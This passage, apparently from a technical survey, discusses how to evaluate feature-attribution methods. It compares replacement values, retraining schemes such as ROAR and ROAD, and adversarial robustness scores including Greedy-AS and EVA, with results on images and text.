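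The insertion ranking changed much less, but that may not be a good reason to prefer insertion. To find out why it was more stable, Picard and colleagues used the network's internal activations to measure how far each altered photo was from the nearest training photo. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. A high insertion score may therefore mainly reflect how quickly a map turns an image unlike the training data into one that resembles it.

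Hsieh and colleagues had earlier found that such shifts can depend on how close the replacement value is to the attribution method's baseline. They set the baseline of both SHAP and integrated gradients to zero, then evaluated the two methods with replacements of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and random values. Both did much better with replacements close to zero than with 0.75, 1 or random values. With random values on ImageNet, SHAP's insertion score was 28.1, below the 31.7 of a random ranking. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, scored 150.8 and changed much less from one replacement to another. These are averages over only 100 images, but the gaps are large.

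Whether it is unfair to test SHAP by replacing pixels with white is debatable when its attributions were computed against black, since they aren't meant to predict the effect of white. A comparison between methods is unfair when the evaluator's replacement matches the baseline of some methods but not others.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Most replacements also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photos and ran ResNet50 on the results. ResNet50 classified one photo of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Scattered black squares do resemble a crossword puzzle. Once a quarter of each photo was black, most of the wrong predictions had little to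 do with what the photo showed.

This can make attributions impossible to tell apart. Jain and colleagues removed the top patches from ResNet50's input images according to four rankings: LIME's for the network itself, LIME's for a copy trained from another random seed, LIME's for a different architecture, and a random one. Removing the patches changed the prediction at about the same rate under all four. LIME also removes patches to compute its scores, so the problem affects the explanation as well as the test. Across eight fill colours, LIME's top patches agreed hardly more than random selections would.

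Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process a photo as a list of patches, so an evaluator can drop patches from the list instead of painting over them. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the photo gone, and removing patches in the order given by its own LIME explanation flipped the prediction faster than using the other three rankings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping patches for the same reason. A shortened list is also unusual input for a model trained on whole photos, so an evaluator should check that the particular model can handle it.

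The standard objection to out-of-distribution inputs is that a drop in performance may come from the strange input rather than the missing features. This concern led Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the mean colour, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on photos altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

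Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the changed prediction is unambiguous, since the evaluator replaced the features. Their own objection starts from people's expectation that an importance score reflects what the model learned from data.

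Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT (trains it further) to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The word's importance is $s(\text{word}) - s(\text{mask})$, where $s$ is the model's score. The fine-tuning data contain no mask tokens, so $s(\text{mask})$ depends largely on the random starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings. Two models could therefore agree on every real word and still give different importance scores. Metrics computed with mask tokens are affected by the same arbitrary factors.

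The argument shows that chance can influence the scores, but not how much. For example, BERT's original training did include mask tokens, although that training had nothing to do with sentiment. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) lends the worry some support. It cites a finding that even untrained models get faithfulness scores well above those of random masking, so a good score doesn't require the model to have learned anything.

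### Five replacements for words

Hase and colleagues compared the five text replacements in the table above. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Since the removed tokens were the same for every replacement, they treated a bigger fall as a sign that the altered text was further from the training data.

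The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa.

Sampled substitutes were often more than 10 points worse than the best replacement, which is surprising because they produce the most natural text. This is probably because accuracy can drop either when the text is unnatural or when the substitute changes the right answer. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible", the text is ordinary but the right answer may have changed. The poor result is a good reason not to use sampled substitutes to remove evidence, but it doesn't show that they are out of distribution.

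### Training the model on masked inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding masked inputs to the training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. In a test on SNLI, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. The largest remaining gap they reported was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed.

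Explanations often scored worse on the retrained models. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points for LIME and from 55.8 to 31.6 for the best of many randomly drawn word sets. On SNLI, LIME's sufficiency score, where lower is better, rose from 20.0 to 27.1. Hase and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores were inflated, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with kinds of input it was not trained on.

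That is probably part of the reason. But a model trained on texts with most of the words missing also learns to predict from the words that remain, so removing the words it relies on most should affect its predictions less. The lower comprehensiveness may therefore partly reflect a real change in the model. This is no problem if the evaluator explains the same model that people will use, but the scores don't apply to a model trained in the ordinary way.

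*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this remedy a requirement. It defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered those kinds of changes. By that definition, even a good score on a masking test can't establish faithfulness if the model's training included no masked text.

### Retraining after the features are gone

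Hooker and colleagues deal with strange inputs in another way, by training new models on them. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour, and make further copies of both sets with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each altered training set, five times over.
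4. Measure accuracy on the matching test set. The lower it is, the better the attribution found the informative pixels.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy with the same ranking stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

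On three photo datasets, including ImageNet, three well-known methods did worse than random rankings: plain gradients, integrated gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the image by averaging their squares and taking their variance, respectively, did far better than random.

The retrained network is not the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the original network very probably used the missing pixels. When accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a network recognises a bird only by its beak, although the feet would serve just as well. A correct attribution highlights the beak, but with the beak removed, the new network learns to use the feet. Its accuracy stays high, so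 the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can judge only large sets of explanations, not individual ones.

### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

The shape or position of the removed region can also reveal the class. Suppose the task is to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. If the attribution covers the object, a retrained network can tell the side from the position of the grey patch. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. A network trained only on the outlines of the removed regions reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos.

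Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the evaluator has to solve the equations together. The evaluator then adds a little noise, because a network could detect pixels filled with exact averages.

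This made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most important pixels were removed first was unrelated to the ranking when the least important were removed first (a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining). With the neighbour averages, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time for one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and keeps the test on the original network. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the technique works only for images, because neighbouring words can't be averaged to replace a missing one.

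ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. Such blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This happens because a network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their surroundings but not a solid block. On a dataset of bird photos, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

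This may also help explain ROAR's original results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Song and colleagues advise reporting each map's smoothness along with its score.

### Keeping the top features instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) found another reason why good methods can fail ROAR. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves every feature with a negative score in place, and some of those belong to the object. If part of a kite raises the logit for "kite" a little and the logits for other classes more, it lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative score. The retrained network can still recognise the kite from the parts that are left.

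Their remedy is to keep the top features and remove the rest, so that a good attribution leads to high accuracy. To save time, they also train less of the network:

| Scheme | What stays in the image | What the evaluator trains | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | all but the top features | a new network | lower accuracy |
| ROAD | all but the top features, with gaps filled | nothing | lower accuracy |
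| KEAR | only the top features | a new network | higher accuracy |
| KAFT | only the top features | the explained network | higher accuracy |
| KAFT-C | only the top features | the explained network's last layer | higher accuracy |

KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than KEAR when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. It also partly answers the objection about explaining a different model, since it changes only the last layer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to adapt a model to altered inputs, and reports better results than earlier metrics on several types of data.

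With 90% of the features removed from three sets of small images, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. Cai and colleagues' three schemes, which keep the top features, consistently ranked integrated gradients first. They take this ranking as a sign that their schemes work, because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. That reasoning is partly circular, because they replace the removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, while the other two methods have no baseline. They argue that a different replacement would itself introduce bias.

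A result on ImageNet is more convincing because it went against their expectations. They measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the top features and removing the features with the largest scores, positive or negative. For integrated gradients, the gap was 21.5 on ResNet50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, where the method was barely distinguishable from chance. Adding noise along the path from the baseline to the image raised the gap to about 30 on both models. The test can therefore detect failures even in a method that might be expected to do well on it.

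It is less clear whether keeping features is a sensitive test in general. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, and found that all the methods scored much the same.

### Controlling how much text remains

Another bias arises when a metric uses attribution scores as probabilities. In soft sufficiency, a metric for language models, the evaluator scales the scores to between 0 and 1, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero. The less the model's output changes, the better the attribution's rating. An attribution with higher scores overall keeps more words, so it tends to get a better rating however it ranks the words.

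*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model. Random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores also had better soft sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089.

Their fix is to choose the expected share of words to keep, $\pi$, and raise every score to a power $\alpha$ that produces it:

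$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one attribution gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores: 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the evaluator keeps 1.8 words on average with the first and 1.26 with the second. Setting $\pi$ to 0.42 gives $\alpha = 2$ for the first and $\alpha = 1$ for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. The evaluator repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve.

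After this adjustment, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on the same film reviews, at 0.551, compared with 0.585 for integrated gradients. The real methods generally beat random scores only when more than half the words remained, which matters to anyone who reads only the top five words of an explanation. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or the methods misorder the top words. The metric still relies on zero embeddings, so it doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem.

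Scores based on the top-k features don't need this correction, because every method removes the same number of features at each step.

### A rule for choosing, and a minimum check

If the model can process an input with parts missing, the evaluator should drop patches for a vision transformer or use the attention mask for text. If the model is still in development, its developers can train it on masked inputs and the evaluator can use the same mask. If the evaluator can't access the attention mask of a finished text model, the mask token is the next best choice. For a finished convolutional network, a reasonable default is to replace removed pixels with averages of their neighbours. The evaluator should preferably remove whole patches, because averaging largely restores scattered pixels.

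Inpainting can put back the information the evaluator is trying to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of the classifier that recognises animals by the snow behind them. When the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. Inpainting is therefore safe only if the background doesn't affect the prediction, which is often what the evaluator is trying to find out. For each model, Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image that brings the activations just before the last layer close to zero. This removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

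A minimum check for any replacement has three parts. First, the evaluator runs the model on an input made entirely of the replacement. If the model confidently predicts a class, as Picard and colleagues found for most of the replacements they tried, the replacement itself counts as evidence. Second, the evaluator includes a random ranking, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does when it requires that masking the supposedly important words hurt performance more than masking random ones. For images, the evaluator also includes random blocks and a blurred copy of each map. Third, the evaluator repeats the comparison with at least one replacement that has a different weakness, such as the mean colour alongside neighbour averages, or deletion alongside the mask token. If two methods swap ranks, the evaluator should report both rankings and not declare a winner.

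## Scoring features by how easily small changes flip the prediction

Since every replacement value has a weakness, Hsieh and colleagues propose a test that does not remove features. The evaluator finds the smallest change to the values of some features that flips the predicted class, called an adversarial perturbation, and measures its size. If a feature matters to the model, a small perturbation of it should be enough to flip the prediction.

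### The robustness score and its two criteria

The robustness score of a set of features $S$ is the size of the smallest change, confined to $S$, that flips the prediction. If $g(x)$ is the predicted class and $\delta$ is the change,

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad g(x+\delta) \neq g(x) \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \notin S$$

The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning four pixels from black (0) to white (1) gives a size of 2, as does changing all 784 pixels of a small image by about 0.07.

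The evaluator calculates two robustness scores for an attribution's top-$k$ features. The first allows only those features to change, and a lower score is better because changing important features should flip the prediction easily. The second allows only the other features to change, and a higher score is better. These criteria correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For images, Hsieh and colleagues calculate both scores with $k$ from 5% to 45% of the pixels, in steps of 5%, and report the area under each curve. For text, they evaluate the top five words and change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

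### Why the plain gradient does well

In a linear model with two classes, the robustness score has an exact formula. Let $m$ be the margin by which the predicted class leads, and let $w_S$ be the weights of the features that may change. A change of size $r$ can lower the margin by at most $r\,\|w_S\|_2$, which happens when the change is proportional to the weights. The smallest flipping change is therefore

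$$\epsilon_S = \frac{m}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

With a margin of 10 and weights of 3, 4 and 0, the scores are:

| Features that may change | Norm of their weights | Smallest flipping change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Feature 2 should come first on both criteria. Flipping the prediction takes a change of size 2.5 if only feature 2 changes, and 3.33 if only the other two change. If feature 1 came first, these numbers would be swapped. In any linear model, the best top-$k$ set consists of the $k$ features with the largest weights in magnitude, which are also the top $k$ when features are ranked by the magnitude of the plain gradient.

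The features' values don't affect this ranking. Suppose the values are 2, 1 and 5, and so contribute 6, 4 and 0 to the margin of 10. Occlusion and integrated gradients, both with a baseline of zero, rank feature 1 first, as does the best order for a deletion test that replaces features with zero. The robustness score measures the effect of a change of fixed size, while the deletion test measures the effect of removing a feature's entire contribution.

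Hsieh and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the gradient did so well on their criteria, and conjectured that it benefits from having no reference value. The linear case suggests a more specific reason. When small changes are enough to flip the prediction, the gradient ranks features in approximately the order that scores best. Its good results therefore come partly from how the criteria are defined, much as occlusion's do for deletion rank correlation.

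The formula also requires the features to share a unit. Pixels do, but in a credit model, expressing income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the ranking.

### Estimating the score with an attack

Finding the smallest flipping change exactly is intractable for a deep network, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack:

1. Choose a maximum size for the change.
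2. Move the input a step in the direction that most damages the prediction.
3. Undo any change to features outside $S$, and shrink the rest if it exceeds the maximum.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to 100 times.
5. If the prediction flipped, try a smaller maximum. If not, try a larger one.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction, since a smaller change may exist that the attack missed. This can make the worse of two feature sets look better, for example when their true scores are 2.5 and 3.3 but the attack finds 3.6 and 3.4. Verification methods provide lower bounds by proving that no change below a certain size can flip the prediction, but Hsieh and colleagues considered them too slow and imprecise to use here.

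An easy but partial check of the attack is whether the curve for the top features ever rises as $k$ increases. Allowing more features to change can never make the smallest flipping change larger, so a rise means the attack failed to find a smaller change that flips the prediction.

### Greedy and Greedy-AS

Searching for the set of features with the best robustness score is also a way to generate an explanation. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the simplest method, Greedy, adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most improves the score.

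Greedy fails when features matter only in combination. In the three-word review, for example, either "great" (G) or "superb" (S) can support the prediction without the other. The smallest flipping changes might look like this, with F for "film" and 12 standing in for "impossible":

| Words that may change | none | G | S | F | GS | GF | SF | GSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest flipping change | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

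Greedy search picks "film" first because it has the lowest score of any single word. The score then stays at 8 whichever word it adds second, although "great" and "superb" together would have scored 1.

Greedy-AS (the letters stand for "aggregation score") considers how much each feature helps on average when it joins a random subset of the others. This average is the Banzhaf value, from the theory of voting power. If $R$ is the set chosen so far, $U$ is the set of $u$ remaining features and $v$ is the robustness score, the value of feature $i$ is

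$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{u-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \big( v(R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(R \cup T) \big)$$

Unlike the Shapley value, this average gives every subset the same weight. In the review, "great" and "superb" each lower the score by 4.5 on average and "film" lowers it by 2, so Greedy-AS picks one of the sentiment words. It then recalculates the averages with that word included and picks the other.

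Hundreds of pixels have too many subsets to try, so Greedy-AS samples 5,000 per round. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the robustness score from which features each subset contains, and the coefficients estimate the Banzhaf values. To save time, it adds 5% of the features per round instead of one. For the second criterion, $v$ becomes the score of the features left out, and the search looks for the largest increase.

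On handwritten digits, averaging reduced the area under the curve for changing only the top features, where lower is better, from 171.6 for Greedy to 82.8 for Greedy-AS. A single regression with no further rounds was almost as good, at 83.6. The further rounds mattered more for the other criterion, where higher is better. The single regression reached 86.4 and the full method 98.0.

### Results on digits, photos and questions

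Hsieh and colleagues tested 100 examples from each of three datasets. They used a convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, a pre-trained ResNet on ImageNet photos, and a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers, on Yahoo! Answers. The BiLSTM sorted texts into ten topics with 71% accuracy. For insertion and deletion, the researchers replaced pixels with random values and words with random vectors. The areas below are comparable only within a row:

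| Dataset and measure | Better | Greedy-AS | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | SHAP | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top features change | lower | 82.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 101.5 | 104.4 | 193.8 |
| MNIST, other features change | higher | 98.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 93.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| MNIST, insertion | higher | 270.8 | 174.2 | 177.1 | 228.6 | 125.9 | 122.0 | 51.7 |
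| MNIST, deletion | lower | 94.2 | 153.6 | 150.9 | 113.2 | 213.3 | 274.8 | 312.1 |
| ImageNet, top features change | lower | 44.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet, other features change | higher | 31.6 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, insertion | higher | 183.7 | 86.2 | 109.9 | 150.8 | 28.1 | 63.9 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet, deletion | lower | 219.5 | 276.8 | 256.5 | 244.9 | 143.3 | 290.1 | 314.8 |
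| Yahoo! Answers, top words change | lower | 2.41 | 2.91 | 3.14 | 2.99 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 7.64 |
| Yahoo! Answers, other words change | higher | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| Yahoo! Answers, insertion | higher | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Yahoo! Answers, deletion | lower | 1.56 | 2.57 | 2.96 | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.07 | 2.63 |

Greedy-AS came first in 11 of the 12 rows, and the gradient came second or third in every robustness row. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS was not significantly better than the gradient when only the top features changed, or on deletion. Greedy-AS took 136 seconds per photo, compared with 0.024 seconds for the gradient.

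The exception is deletion on ImageNet, where SHAP had the best score by far, 143 against 220. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's scattered pixels are adversarial artifacts, which are easy to disturb but have little to do with what the photo shows. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because flipping the prediction took a larger change when only SHAP's top pixels could change (60.0) than when only random pixels could (56.1). The prediction is therefore not especially sensitive to small changes in SHAP's top pixels, though it could still be sensitive to large ones, such as replacement with noise. SHAP's lead also depends on the replacement value. SHAP scored best with random values and with zero, while Greedy-AS scored best with the other four constant values tested.

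The changes needed to flip a prediction are not always small. The image curves span 40 percentage points, so dividing the area under a curve by 40 gives the average size of the change. On MNIST, flipping a prediction by changing only randomly chosen pixels took an average change of 4.8, equivalent to turning 23 pixels from black to white. The altered image therefore stays close to the original when the attribution is good, but can be far from it when the attribution is bad.

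### A metric that favours its own method

Greedy-AS was designed to optimise the robustness score, so ranking first on that score shows only that its search works. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the insertion and deletion results as more objective evidence. They also argue that a set of features that protects the prediction against the worst possible change should protect it against any replacement value.

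This argument holds only for replacements no larger than the changes the attack needed to flip the prediction. On MNIST, the average flipping change outside Greedy-AS's top features was about 2.5. Replacing 55% of the pixels with random values, as the last step of the insertion curve does, is a change of about 12, and the robustness score provides no guarantee at that distance.

A later test contradicts the insertion and deletion results. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) compared Greedy-AS with up to ten other methods, also using random replacement values. Greedy-AS again had the best robustness scores on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But it had the worst deletion and insertion scores of the nine methods tested on MNIST, and the worst insertion score of the eleven tested on ImageNet. This result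 isn't conclusive, because the networks were different and Fel and colleagues were introducing a competing method, but it does mean that Greedy-AS's success on other metrics may not carry over to other models.

Fel and colleagues attribute part of Greedy-AS's advantage to the PGD attack. Greedy-AS finds features with PGD, and the evaluator scores them with PGD, so a weakness in the attack affects both. Scoring with a different attack would remove this overlap, though Greedy-AS would still optimise the quantity the evaluator measures.

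Fel and colleagues' method, EVA, replaces the attack with verification. It bounds the network's outputs over every possible change up to a given size, including how far another class could overtake the predicted one. It then repeats the calculation with one region of the image held fixed. The more this lowers the bound, the more important the region is. On MNIST, EVA's robustness score was 0.069, close to Greedy-AS's 0.061, and it produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS. For ImageNet, they had to estimate some of the bounds by sampling, so those bounds are no longer guaranteed.

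*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats a proof that EVA's ranking is optimal for the robustness score "from a certain stage". The ranking reaches that stage when the top k features include every feature altered by the smallest change that flips the prediction. Under the size measure Hsieh and colleagues use, this change usually alters nearly every pixel a little, so the proof establishes almost nothing about the top of the ranking, which is the part people read.

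### Brittle pixels

Neural networks can be vulnerable to tiny changes in pixels that mean nothing to people, and a search for easy flips may find those pixels. Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions Greedy-AS selects can still be meaningful. In their examples, it concentrates on a dog's face where other methods produce scattered dots, and on text, its keywords matched the ones people chose better overall than other methods' keywords did. This is evidence of plausibility, but a faithful explanation ought to highlight brittle pixels if the model does rely on them.

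Even so, brittleness is a practical problem, because the explanation can change when the image hardly does. Hsieh and colleagues searched within a distance of 0.1 of the original MNIST images for images whose top 20% of pixels overlapped least with the original's. For Greedy-AS, 61% of the original top pixels dropped out of the top 20%, compared with 45% for the gradient and 20% for expected gradients. They think this reflects the model's own sensitivity, and suggest using a more robust model or smoothing the explanation.

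*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes some tests of attribution stability for also measuring the model's adversarial robustness. The robustness score has a similar problem when it is used across models. Flipping the prediction of a model trained to resist attacks takes larger changes whichever features the attribution selects, so raw scores are comparable only between attribution methods applied to the same model.

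### Results on text

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied the first criterion to text in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, calling it "sensitivity". They tested BERT and a BiLSTM on 200 texts each from SST-2 (film reviews), Yelp reviews and AGNews (news articles). They also turned the attack into an attribution method that takes several small PGD steps on all the words at once, then scores each word by how far its embedding has moved. With one step, this becomes the plain gradient.

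The attack-based method had the best sensitivity for both models on all three datasets, and the gradient was usually second. Removing words gave a very different ranking, as two of the six combinations show:

| Method | BERT, SST-2: sensitivity (lower is better) | BERT, SST-2: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BiLSTM, AGNews: sensitivity (lower is better) | BiLSTM, AGNews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
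|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-based | 0.542 | 0.373 | 9.74 | 0.113 |
| Gradient | 0.546 | 0.371 | 10.49 | 0.061 |
| LIME | 0.626 | 0.562 | 11.92 | 0.591 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 | 0.498 | 12.57 | 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 | 0.420 | 12.61 | 0.657 |
| Random | 0.853 | 0.202 | 13.71 | 0.062 |

On the news articles, the gradient had the second-best sensitivity but was no better than random on comprehensiveness. One likely reason is that the gradient's length has no sign. Yin and colleagues give the example of the word "hate" in a text that a model classifies as positive. Removing "hate" hardly lowers the score for "positive", but replacing it with an even more negative verb might flip the prediction. Ranking "hate" highly therefore improves sensitivity but not comprehensiveness. Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.061 to 0.345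 for the BiLSTM on news but lowered it for BERT, so the missing sign can't be the whole explanation.

Another experiment supports the claim that small changes disturb a model less than removal does. Yin and colleagues tested a parser, a model that outputs the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser's output had a similarity of 0.95 or 0.96 to the original after they perturbed the top words, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 after they removed words. But an altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to a real word, so the input is still artificial.

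### Undoing an invisible change

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, start with an adversarial perturbation. They add 1 or −1 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, using the gradient to choose the sign that should lower the class probability. People can't see the change, but it usually lowers the probability. They then restore the original pixels in the order given by the attribution and measure the area under the probability curve. A larger area is better.

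They compared 14 attribution methods and two dummy maps, one of random noise and one from an edge detector that never uses the network. They tested 15 combinations, pairing five convolutional networks with ImageNet, pet photos and chest X-rays. A sound metric should rank the noise last and the edge detector second to last, and the new metric did both in all 15 combinations. Deletion ranked the noise last in only two, and on average it scored the noise (0.302, where lower is better) ahead of Grad-CAM (0.310). With the new metric, the probability held steady or rose in 97% of the steps that restored pixels, compared with 67% for ordinary insertion.

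SmoothGrad came first with 0.562 and the plain gradient second with 0.544. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best current method, but the metric is biased towards gradients. In the linear model with weights of 3, 4 and 0, changing each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the margin by $7\varepsilon$. Restoring feature 2 recovers $4\varepsilon$ and restoring feature 1 recovers $3\varepsilon$, so ranking features by gradient size is optimal. The test is a good way to measure the effect of tiny changes, but it is only weak evidence that gradients are the best explanation for someone who wants to know what would happen if an object were missing.

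It is also unclear how closely the altered images resemble the network's training images. Nieradzik and colleagues say that similar images probably occurred in training, because the distribution of pixel values barely changes. But they choose the pattern of changes to change this network's prediction, and a camera would almost never produce that pattern by chance. The altered image is closer to the original than one with black patches, but a network can still react to it abnormally.

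### Absent features as evidence

On a handwritten 7, Greedy-AS highlights the black pixels in the gap at the upper left, because turning them white would make the digit look like a 9 and easily flip the prediction. This may seem wrong, since a person asked to explain the 7 would probably point to the white strokes rather than to pixels where nothing is drawn.

Hsieh and colleagues consider this a strength. The gap is part of why the digit is a 7 and not a 9, and a test that replaces pixels with black would miss it, just as it misses the dark dog. As a result, Greedy-AS's deletion score on MNIST was 252 with black as the replacement, far worse than SHAP's 66, although Greedy-AS had easily beaten SHAP with random replacements.

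The reply is convincing for the gap in the 7, which has a specific location in the image. It is less helpful for a class defined by the absence of something that could have been anywhere, such as "no dog in the photo". Nieradzik and colleagues list this as a limitation of both their metric and attribution maps in general, since no particular region contains the evidence.

Crediting absent features makes a heatmap harder to read. The same colour can mark a stroke that supports a 7 and a gap where an extra stroke would undermine it, just as a list of top words for a positive review can include both "great" and "hate". Evaluators using the robustness score should therefore report the direction of the flipping change as well as its size. For digits, Fel and colleagues test increases and decreases in brightness separately, and colour each area by whether a stroke would have to be added or removed.

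## Searching for the most important words

Greedy-AS searches for the features with the best robustness score. Zhou and Shah ask why people don't do this with other metrics too. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, it seems roundabout to compute LIME or integrated gradients and then check their scores. You could instead search for the ranking that scores best and use that as the explanation.

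The search might take too long, and a ranking optimised for one metric might do well only on that metric.

### Which metrics a search can optimise

Zhou and Shah say that an explanation "solves" a metric for a given input if no other explanation scores better. Occlusion solves deletion rank correlation without any search, but solving comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires one. Two properties of these metrics make the search practical.

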